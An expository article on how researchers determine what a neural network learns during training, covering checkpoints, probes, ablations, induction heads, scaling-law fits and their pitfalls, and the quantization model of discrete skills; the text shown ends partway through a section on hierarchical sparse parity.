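# How to tell what a neural network learns at each stage of training

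## What it means to say that a model has learned something by a given point

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means finding good values for them, usually by gradient descent. A computer runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce it, and makes all those changes together. That is one training step, and training a large model takes a hundred thousand or more. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the error measure, but nobody specifies what the network should learn from the examples, so people have to investigate that afterwards.

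A language model's training examples are text, and its task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott uses the line "I like my coffee with cream and", after which a good model should give "sugar" a high probability. The loss for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. It is about 0.69 nats for a probability of one half and 2.3 nats for a tenth. The curve that people plot during training shows this loss averaged over many tokens. Trott objects that the average combines grammar, word meanings and anything else the model may be learning at different times.

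Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The vectors at any intermediate point are the model's activations. They change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed until the next training step. Each layer includes a set of attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head gives a weight to every earlier position and carries information forward from those with the most weight. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

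### Checkpoints

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a model is a snapshot of a process. If so, studying the process takes more than one snapshot. These snapshots are called checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at some point in the training run. Most published models come with only the last checkpoint.

In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released sixteen models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at the random starting point, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the regular checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart in a run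 of 300 billion. A later extension, PolyPythia, adds nine runs with other random seeds at each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used these runs and the originals to compare ten runs of the same model.

The Allen Institute for AI has done something similar on a larger scale with its OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every intermediate checkpoint of the next generation's 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, along with the data and code.

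Public checkpoints can be faulty. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports that differently labelled checkpoints in some copies of Pythia 2.8B contain identical parameters, and *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) leaves out that size for the same reason. To a researcher who missed the fault, the model would seem to stop learning between those checkpoints.

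### Four senses of "learned"

Suppose someone claims that a model had learned a rule by step 5,000. The claim could mean any of these:

- The outputs show it. On examples that call for the rule, the model gets the answer right.
- It is decodable. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, can recover the relevant information from them.
- The computation depends on it. If a researcher removes or replaces the part of the model that carries the information (an ablation), the outputs change.
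- The parameters that implement it have formed. The weights that do the work are at or near their final values.

People often switch between these four claims, which can mislead because they can become true at different steps. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small example with two equally common classes, 0 and 1. The hidden state equals the correct class, Z. The output layer gives class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of Z − 2, and the model predicts the class with the higher score. It therefore always predicts class 0, even though the hidden state always contains the right answer.

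We can turn the example into a small training run by multiplying Z by a weight w, so that the score of class 1 becomes wZ − 2. The weight starts at 0 and grows by 0.01 per step until it reaches 4.

| Step | w | Probe accuracy on the hidden state | Drop in class 1's score when the hidden state goes from 1 to 0 | Accuracy of the answers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 50% | 1.13 |
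| 100 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 50% | 0.72 |
| 201 | 2.01 | 100% | 2.01 | 100% | 0.41 |
| 400 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 100% | 0.13 |

The class is decodable at step 0, before any training. From step 1 onward, the scores depend on the hidden state. All the answers become correct at step 201. The weight reaches its final value at step 400, but if half that value counts as "formed", it forms at step 200. The loss falls smoothly, with no distinct change at step 201.

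Real models also show a gap between what a probe can detect and what the model can report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 a list of nine short sentences, added an extra vector to its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence had changed. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. Dating the ability by the probe therefore puts it much earlier in training than dating it by the model's answers. The size of the gap depends on the set-up. Rubin and colleagues chose this setting after trying others, and when they added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model scored only 37.7%.

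At step 0, when the parameters were still random, the probe already scored 37.2%, against 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels. The network had not yet learned anything, so being able to decode information from a network is not by itself evidence of learning. A probe's score means little without the score on the untrained network for comparison.

A model may also not use information that a probe can decode. Xun trained probes on six sizes of Pythia and found them almost perfect by step 1,000. Xun then pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found. In 43 of 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, this changed the answers no more than pushing in random directions did. Xun tried only one simple kind of push at a single layer, so the model may still use the information in some other form, but the probe's success doesn't prove that it does. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability,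 and Vice Versa* (2025) found that middle-layer activations in a vision model that counts objects influenced the answer even though a probe could only weakly decode the count from them.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives a good example of parameters that have not formed yet. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with Mary. In Pythia 160M, accuracy in choosing between the two names drops to about 32% at step 2,000, which is worse than chance, and later climbs to nearly perfect. Meanwhile, the loss on ordinary text keeps falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Dahiya and Blondin trace the dip in accuracy to two mechanisms that develop at different times. At the low point, some attention heads already copy the repeated name towards the output, and neutralising them improves the answers. The head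 that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model does almost nothing yet, and puts less than 1% of its attention on the second "John".

Dahiya and Blondin then copied that head's final parameters into the early checkpoint. Across three model sizes, this recovered 35 to 68 percent of the total improvement in the margin between the two names. A good part of the surrounding network could already work with the finished head before training had produced it.

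### Content, stage, and three questions

The content of learning is what the model acquired, stated specifically enough that somebody can check it. It can be a regularity in the data, a skill, a fact or a computation. For example, "when one of two names has appeared twice, the model continues with the other" counts as content because one can write test sentences for it, while "the representations became more organised" is too vague to test.

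A stage is an interval of training defined by a stated measurement, such as the span between two plateaus of a curve. Where a stage begins and ends depends on the measurement. The miniature run above has a boundary at step 201 when measured by accuracy, but none when measured by loss.

Researchers describe training in many ways, from formulas for the loss to dictionaries of internal features. These methods can be compared by whether they identify what the model learned, show when it learned it, and show that the model uses it. A method can do well on one of these criteria and provide no information about the others. The average loss shows precisely when the model improved, but not what it learned. Ablating a head can show that the model needs it without showing what the model needs it for. A probe tests for content that the researcher chose in advance, so it cannot discover anything that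 nobody thought to label.

Researchers usually date learning by an emergence time, the first checkpoint at which a score passes a stated threshold. This date depends on the threshold, and it can't be more precise than the gap between checkpoints, which in Pythia is 1,000 steps for nearly the whole run. To locate their dip more precisely, Dahiya and Blondin used a separately trained 160M model with a checkpoint every 50 steps around the dip, and found its low point at step 2,850.

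### Two things called modes

Papers that describe training in terms of modes use the word for two quite different objects. Both can come from singular value decomposition, which writes any table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern pairs one direction among the rows with one among the columns, and has a strength, called its singular value. The row directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the column directions.

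Take a table of how strongly two animals go with two properties in some training data:

| | trout | robin |
|---|---|---|
| moves | 2 | 2 |
| flies (+) or swims (−) | −1 | 1 |

Its decomposition is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=2\sqrt{2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}&\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\end{pmatrix}+\sqrt{2}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}&\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\end{pmatrix}$$

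The stronger pattern, with singular value 2.83, pairs "moves" with both animals equally. The weaker pattern, with singular value 1.41, pairs flying or swimming with the difference between robin and trout. Multiplying out each pattern and adding the results gives the original table.

A data mode is a pattern in the inputs paired with a pattern in the outputs. Data modes are properties of the training data, so one can compute them without training a network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that some networks tend to learn modes with larger singular values earlier. Such a network would learn what trout and robins share before it learned how they differ.

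The same four numbers can instead describe two parameters at two checkpoints, with a row for each checkpoint, a column for each parameter, and entries giving each parameter's distance from its starting value. The arithmetic doesn't change, but the stronger pattern is now a direction in parameter space along which both parameters move equally, and it is active only at the first checkpoint. This is a trajectory mode. In a real run, the table has a row for each checkpoint and millions or billions of columns. A trajectory mode shows which parameters moved together and when, but not what the model learned. Finding that out takes a further step, such as measuring which examples the model predicts better as its parameters move in that direction.

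### Induction heads

The induction head is the best-known case in language models of a learned ability whose timing in training has been identified. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two properties, tested on random tokens that repeat. The first is prefix matching, which means the head attends to the token right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. The second is copying, which means the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to. Together, these make the model more likely to predict B after a sequence A B … A, whatever A and B are.

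If token B followed token A earlier in a text, an ordinary transformer needs two attention heads in different layers to predict B when A appears again. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so B's position records that A came before it. When A reappears, the induction head, in the later layer, uses that record to locate B and copies B as the prediction for the next token. A one-layer model has no later layer for the induction head.

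Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The training loss has a bump in the same window, where it falls more steeply than just before or after. They measured how much the models gained from a longer context by subtracting the loss at the 500th token of a passage from the loss at the 50th. The gain rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within the window and stayed there. The one-layer model showed no bump and never formed induction heads.

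A bump in the loss curve shows when a model changed, but not what it learned. To find that out, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens before and after the bump, using the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The model became much better at predicting "leys" in "The Dursleys", because the name had occurred earlier in the passage. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then and the model now wrongly predicted it again. The new mistake is stronger evidence that the model had learned to repeat earlier sequences, since many kinds of progress would improve its predictions on *Harry Potter*, but few would make it worse at exactly that word.

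The evidence that models use induction heads to benefit from context is stronger for small models than for large ones. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, nearly all the gain from context disappeared. For their full-scale models, they had no ablations and only about 15 snapshots from training, so the evidence there is only that the heads and the gain appear together. What a model depends on can also change during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that, in a small transformer, cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output hurt performance early in training but had almost no effect at the end, once the induction heads in the second layer had taken over.

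The window is so short that widely spaced checkpoints can miss it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples its models roughly every 20 billion tokens, which is often enough to study the order in which skills appear over the first trillion. But a change that begins at 2.5 billion tokens and ends at 5 billion would fall between two checkpoints.

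## What scaling laws and the total loss can show

Training computes the loss at every step, so the loss curve covers the steps between checkpoints. Engineers can also forecast a large model's final loss before training it by using a scaling law, which is a formula fitted to the losses of many smaller models.

### The formula and a prediction from it

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the form that most researchers still use. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with

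$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are fitted constants.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Even a perfect model of English could not bring the loss to zero, because many different words could follow "I had lunch with". A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited amount of text. Each doubling of N or D shrinks its term by roughly a fifth, so later doublings reduce the loss less than earlier ones.

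Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for about 240 of the original runs from a published figure and fitted the formula again. The two sets of constants give these predictions for Chinchilla:

| | Original fit | Re-estimate |
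|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Loss from limited size, A/N^α | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data, B/D^β | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |

A loss of 1.97 nats corresponds to giving the true next token a geometric average probability of about 14%. The two totals differ by only 0.05 nats, but the original fit attributes almost twice as much loss to limited data as the new one does. As a result, for a budget like Chinchilla's, the recommended amount of training data is about 70 tokens per parameter with the original constants and about 20 with the new ones, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used.

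The original fit was off mainly because the fitting program stopped too early, which also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with more precise readings from the figure and got a range more than forty times as wide.

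### What forecasts are good for, and how far to trust them

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, roughly 6 × N × D. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from smaller runs that a model with fewer parameters and more data than Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, would perform better for the same compute. They then trained Chinchilla with as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it did better on a large range of tests.

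Forecasts have since become more exact. Marin, an open development project, trained a set of models called Delphi and registered a forecast of the largest one's final loss in advance. That model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss, according to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models.

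A forecast also helps engineers catch a faulty run. Biderman and colleagues note in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that labs look for problems when the loss early in a run doesn't match predictions. The loss won't show whether the fault is in the data, the code or the settings, but it gives engineers a reason to look before spending the whole budget.

Not every fit is as accurate as Delphi's. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. The differences look larger in compute than in loss because the curve is so flat. With the re-estimated constants,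 doubling Chinchilla's compute would lower its loss by only about 1%.

The choice of runs can make the constants impossible to separate. Suppose that every run uses k tokens per parameter, so that D = kN, and that α and β are equal. The formula then becomes

$$L=E+\frac{A+B/k^{\alpha}}{N^{\alpha}}$$

and the data determine only the sum A + B/k^α. Any trade-off between A and B that keeps this sum the same fits equally well. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, point out that many studies come close to this case, since they use one or a few fixed ratios and the two exponents are usually similar.

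Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that scaling laws hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

The formula can also be wrong. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted it without the constant E to Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the resulting curve predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. The formula can also fail when data is repeated. Because it adds the size and data terms separately, it implies that having less data raises the loss of small and large models by the same amount. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues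 (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters for many passes over small datasets, and found that the increase in loss was greater for larger models. A formula that links the two terms fitted their results better.

### Finished runs and a single training curve

D in the formula is the length, in tokens, of a complete run, so a scaling law does not describe one model's progress during training. A training curve looks similar because it also has tokens on its horizontal axis and falls steeply before flattening. The two curves differ because of the learning rate, which sets how large a change each training step makes. Engineers usually lower it over the course of a run, so a model halfway through has not yet had the small, late adjustments that a finished model has had.

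A Pythia checkpoint at 150 billion tokens comes from the middle of a run planned for 300 billion. A model of the same size whose learning-rate schedule was planned for 150 billion tokens should have a lower loss. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) argues that "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) underestimated what shorter runs could achieve because it used one schedule length for all its models. With ten times the compute, the 2020 paper recommends 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens, while the 2022 paper recommends increasing both by about 3.2 times.

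When Lourie and colleagues fitted their law to runs that lowered the learning rate, the squared error of its forecast for a larger test model fell by 98%. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a separate law for the loss within one run, based on how the loss changes at different positions in the text.

Engineers checking a run halfway through therefore need a loss curve predicted for its learning-rate schedule. Anyone trying to work out when a model learned something also has to consider the schedule. Delphi's recipe, for example, lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training. If the loss starts to fall faster during that period, the schedule is a more likely cause than a new skill.

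### Why the total does not identify the content

Suppose half the tokens in a test text are brackets that close earlier ones, and the other half are names that repeat earlier names. The loss on each kind is 3 nats before the model learns to predict it and 1 nat afterwards. In one run, the model learns to predict the brackets at step 1,000 and the names at step 3,000. In another, it learns them in the opposite order.

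| Step | Run 1: brackets | Run 1: names | Run 2: brackets | Run 2: names | Average loss in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two runs have the same loss curve throughout, although they have entirely different skills at step 2,000. A third run that half-learned both skills at step 1,000 and finished learning both at step 3,000 would also have this curve.

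In general, the total loss at step t is

$$L(t)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(t)$$

where w_i is the share of tokens of kind i and ℓ_i is the average loss on them. Someone who sees L fall by 0.02 nats learns only that the weighted changes add up to that amount. The cause could be a skill that saves 2 nats on 1% of the tokens, or one that saves 0.2 nats on 10% of them. Unequal weights would give the bracket and name skills drops of different sizes, but matching each drop to its skill would still require knowing those sizes beforehand. The total can also fall while the model gets worse at something, as Pythia 160M did for a time at choosing between two names.

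A smooth loss curve is no evidence that learning was gradual, either, because many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose there is a long list of skills, and skill number p contributes 1/p² to the loss until the model acquires it, all at once, at time p. The loss left after time t is the sum of 1/p² over all p > t, which is close to 1/t for large t.

| Time | Loss just before | Loss just after | Share of the loss removed |
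|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 0.645 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.01005 | 0.00995 | 1% |

The first drop in the loss is obvious on a graph, but by the hundredth the drops are too small to see. Even though the network learns each skill all at once, the loss curve looks like the smooth power law in a scaling formula.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that training can produce this pattern. They studied a two-layer network that learns to imitate a target made of many components of decreasing strength. The network makes almost no progress on a component for a long time, then learns it abruptly, and weaker components take longer. If component p has strength 1/p, the time needed to learn it grows in proportion to p, and the loss falls roughly as 1/t, as in the table. The proof assumes artificial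 data and components that don't overlap. It shows that many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth loss curve, but not how often this happens in language models. The hypothesis that language models acquire discrete skills, called quanta, relies on the same kind of sum.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) provides some direct evidence from real training. It followed versions of BERT, a model that fills in hidden words. In a version whose training discouraged a syntactic pattern of attention, the ability to use word sequences of different lengths improved in a series of jumps, starting with the longest. The validation loss looked smooth over the same period.

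Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps without choosing the skills in advance. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped its predictions by the shape of their individual loss curves. The groups corresponded to digit positions in the answer. Even the loss on one example can combine several skills, so a group for carrying a digit appeared only when they also split the loss along directions in parameter space.

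Larger models also gain different abilities at different times while the total loss falls steadily. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues tested Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved throughout most of training, while most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer choices, came late and suddenly.

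### From the loss to particular abilities

If particular abilities followed the loss closely enough, researchers could still use it to estimate what a model can do. One obstacle is that, even on a single token, the model with the lower loss can be the one that predicts wrongly. Suppose one model gives the true token a probability of 0.3 and every other token less, while a second gives the true token 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5. The second model has the lower loss, 0.92 nats against 1.20, but if both output their most probable token, only the first is right. For this reason, Yue, Zhou and colleagues measure how often the true token ranks among the top predictions and fit a separate scaling law to that frequency in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025).

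Loss predicts performance well on some whole tasks but not on others. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from earlier research on the relation between loss and performance. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it was noisy, jumped suddenly, changed direction, got worse as the loss improved, or showed no trend.

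The results also depended on the text used to measure the loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on the C4 corpus, models trained on another corpus, RedPajama, seemed to do better at a given loss than models trained on C4 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The order reversed when they measured the loss on computer code. Some of the irregularity came from the design of the experiments. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one collection of models because their losses were too similar, but showed a clearer trend in a collection with a wider range of losses.

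Researchers have had more success when they choose the measurements carefully. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three datasets and used them to forecast performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many academic subjects. They fitted one curve to predict the loss on the test's correct answers from compute, and an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from that loss. The second curve also predicted accuracy for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models that they had left out of the fit.

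Held and colleagues' MMLU forecast depended on the question format. When models answered with only a letter, scale explained 28% of the variation in loss. When the calculation included the full text of each answer, scale explained 61%, and the best accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 81.3%. They chose the full-text format after comparing several, so their result shows that careful measurement can make MMLU predictable. This is consistent with the finding that many tasks are unpredictable in their usual form.

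Delphi's developers use the same two steps for MMLU, the programming test HumanEval, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Below about 10²¹ operations of training compute, accuracy stays near chance while the probabilities of correct answers improve smoothly. An ability would therefore appear to emerge later when measured by accuracy than when measured by probability. The developers take the curve relating probability to accuracy from other developers' models, so this kind of forecast needs existing models that can already do the task.

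A forecast can also work without any information about what the model learned. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, 2025) predicted how often models trained with more compute would solve a problem at least once in k attempts. It compared formulas based on compute alone, on parameters and tokens, and on the probability that models trained with less compute gave to correct solutions. All three predicted about equally well, even though compute measures only how much training took place.

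The relation between compute and ability can also change over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the highest scores that developers could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted these limits to earlier models and tested them on later ones. The error was below 2% on four of six benchmarks, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising.

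Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. This suggests that the opposite orders of learning in the bracket example may be uncommon among models that share their data. Researchers could then test what one model can do at a particular loss and expect much the same from another at that loss. They would still have to run those tests, because they can't work out from the loss which abilities to look for.

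A reliable overall trend can hide very uneven progress. When Held and colleagues trained models on the Nemotron-CC dataset and raised the compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, the loss on MMLU's science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56. The loss on the humanities questions started at 3.16, and their fitted curve put it at 1.61 by the end, a drop about 1.7 times as large. An average over both groups would have shown one smooth decline.

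## Splitting the loss into separate skills

Many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth loss curve. Researchers would like to recover the individual improvements from the curve, but many different sets of skills could produce the same curve, so they have to start with an assumption about its parts. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the parts are discrete skills, which it calls quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm, or a rule such as continuing a numbered list. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which ones it has.

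### How a list of skills produces a scaling law

The quantization model has two further assumptions. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the share of tokens that need each quantum follows a power law. With the quanta numbered from the most to the least often needed, the probability that a random token needs quantum k is

$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here α is a positive number, and larger values make the later quanta rarer. Dividing by ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

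Suppose that each token needs exactly one quantum, and that its loss is b without that quantum and a with it. A model with the first n quanta still has a loss of b on every token that needs a later one, so its average loss is

$$L_n=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k\;\approx\;a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The last step replaces the sum with an integral, which is accurate for large n. The loss above the floor a is therefore proportional to n^−α. With α = 0.4, b = 3 nats and a = 1 nat, the figures are:

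| Quanta learned | Share of tokens whose quantum is missing | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 1 | 68% | 2.36 |
| 10 | 31% | 1.63 |
| 100 | 13% | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 1.04 |

After the first few quanta, each tenfold increase in their number multiplies the remaining excess by about 0.4.

A scaling law also depends on how n grows with the number of parameters N or the amount of data D. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters has ten times the quanta, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). If a model learns a quantum only after seeing a fixed number of examples that need it, rare quanta require much more data, so n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)) and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The same exponent applies to training steps if the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. For α = 0.4,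 the exponents are 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data or steps.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input contains 100 random bits and a label that picks out a subtask. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among them is odd or even (their parity). The subtasks' frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4. During training, the loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly.

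The timing matched the theory only roughly. Learning time was proportional to p^−0.81 instead of p^−1, where p is the subtask's frequency, so a subtask that was ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn. As a result, the loss fell faster with training steps than predicted, with a power-law exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. The experiment can't show that language consists of discrete skills, because its designers built separate subtasks into the problem.

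### Looking for quanta in a language model

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of seven sizes on about 10 million tokens. The losses didn't bunch around two values, as they would if every token needed one all-or-nothing skill. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at a particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes.

Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several, each of which lowers the loss a little. The hypothesis is hard to refute because a sharp drop in loss counts as one quantum and a gradual drop counts as many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also did only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

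To find candidate quanta, they used gradients. The gradient for one prediction lists how much its loss would change with a small change to each parameter. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the smallest Pythia model and choose 10,000 tokens to which it gives a probability above about 90%. Leave out tokens that it could predict by copying an earlier sequence.
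2. Compute the gradient for each token and scale it to length 1.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients.
4. Group the tokens so that gradients within a group are similar, for example into 400 clusters.

Many, but not all, of the clusters made sense. One contained different numbers, each the correct next token in a sequence of numbers. Most clusters contained a single repeated token, usually in contexts that called for it for the same reason. In a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster consisted of "time" after "Once upon a".

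Polygenic tokens blur these clusters. Suppose predictions using only skill A have the gradient (1, 0), and predictions using only skill B have (0, 1). A token that needs both might have (0.71, 0.71), which is equally close to each. The clustering algorithm has to put it with A, with B, or in a third cluster that looks like a separate skill. Michaud and colleagues chose tokens that the model already predicted confidently, partly because they expected more of these to be monogenic. They consider it unrealistic to assume that all are.

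They also checked whether the cluster sizes followed the predicted power law. The Pythia models' average loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083, so cluster size should fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The test is weak because the same procedure gave a slope of about −1.1 on the parity problem, where the true slope was −1.4. The predicted slope also depends on the scaling formula. The re-estimated Chinchilla formula, which includes a constant E, has an exponent of about 0.35. That would predict a slope of −1.35, which the measurement would also fit.

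If the exponent of 0.083 is right, language involves an extremely large number of rare skills. A network that learned ten times as many quanta would remove only 17% of its excess loss, and halving that loss would take about 4,200 times as many.

The clusters suggest what a finished model has learned, once somebody has read the examples and found what they have in common. They don't show when the model learned it, because all the gradients come from one checkpoint.

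### When one skill makes another easier

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but some are much easier to learn after others. For example, a network that has learned to square a number can compute x⁸ by squaring three times. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds these dependencies to the theory.

They define the demand for a quantum, p, as the share of examples that need it. To acquire the quantum, the parameters have to move a distance d in some direction. On the examples that need it, the gradient pushes in that direction with an average strength s. The other examples contribute almost nothing, so with a learning rate η, one training step makes progress of about η × p × s. The time to acquire the quantum is then

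$$T\approx\frac{d}{\eta\,p\,s}\;\propto\;\frac{\kappa}{p},\qquad \kappa=\frac{d}{s}$$

The ratio κ is the conditional complexity. It is conditional because both d and s depend on what the network can already do.

The order in which a network learns two skills can depend on how often the training examples require each one. Suppose a parent skill has a complexity of 1, and a child skill has a complexity of 3 without the parent and 1 with it. If examples require both equally often, the network learns the parent at time 1, before it could have learned the child directly at time 3. If examples require the child five times as often, the network learns it directly at time 3/5, before it learns the parent.

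Minniti and colleagues tested this with hierarchical sparse parity, a version of the parity problem in which some functions build on others. Each function has its own pair of bits. A function at the top of the hierarchy returns the parity of its pair. Every other function combines the parity of its pair with its parent's output using NAND, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The network receives only the bits, a label for the function and the correct answer, so it has to discover any shared structure itself.

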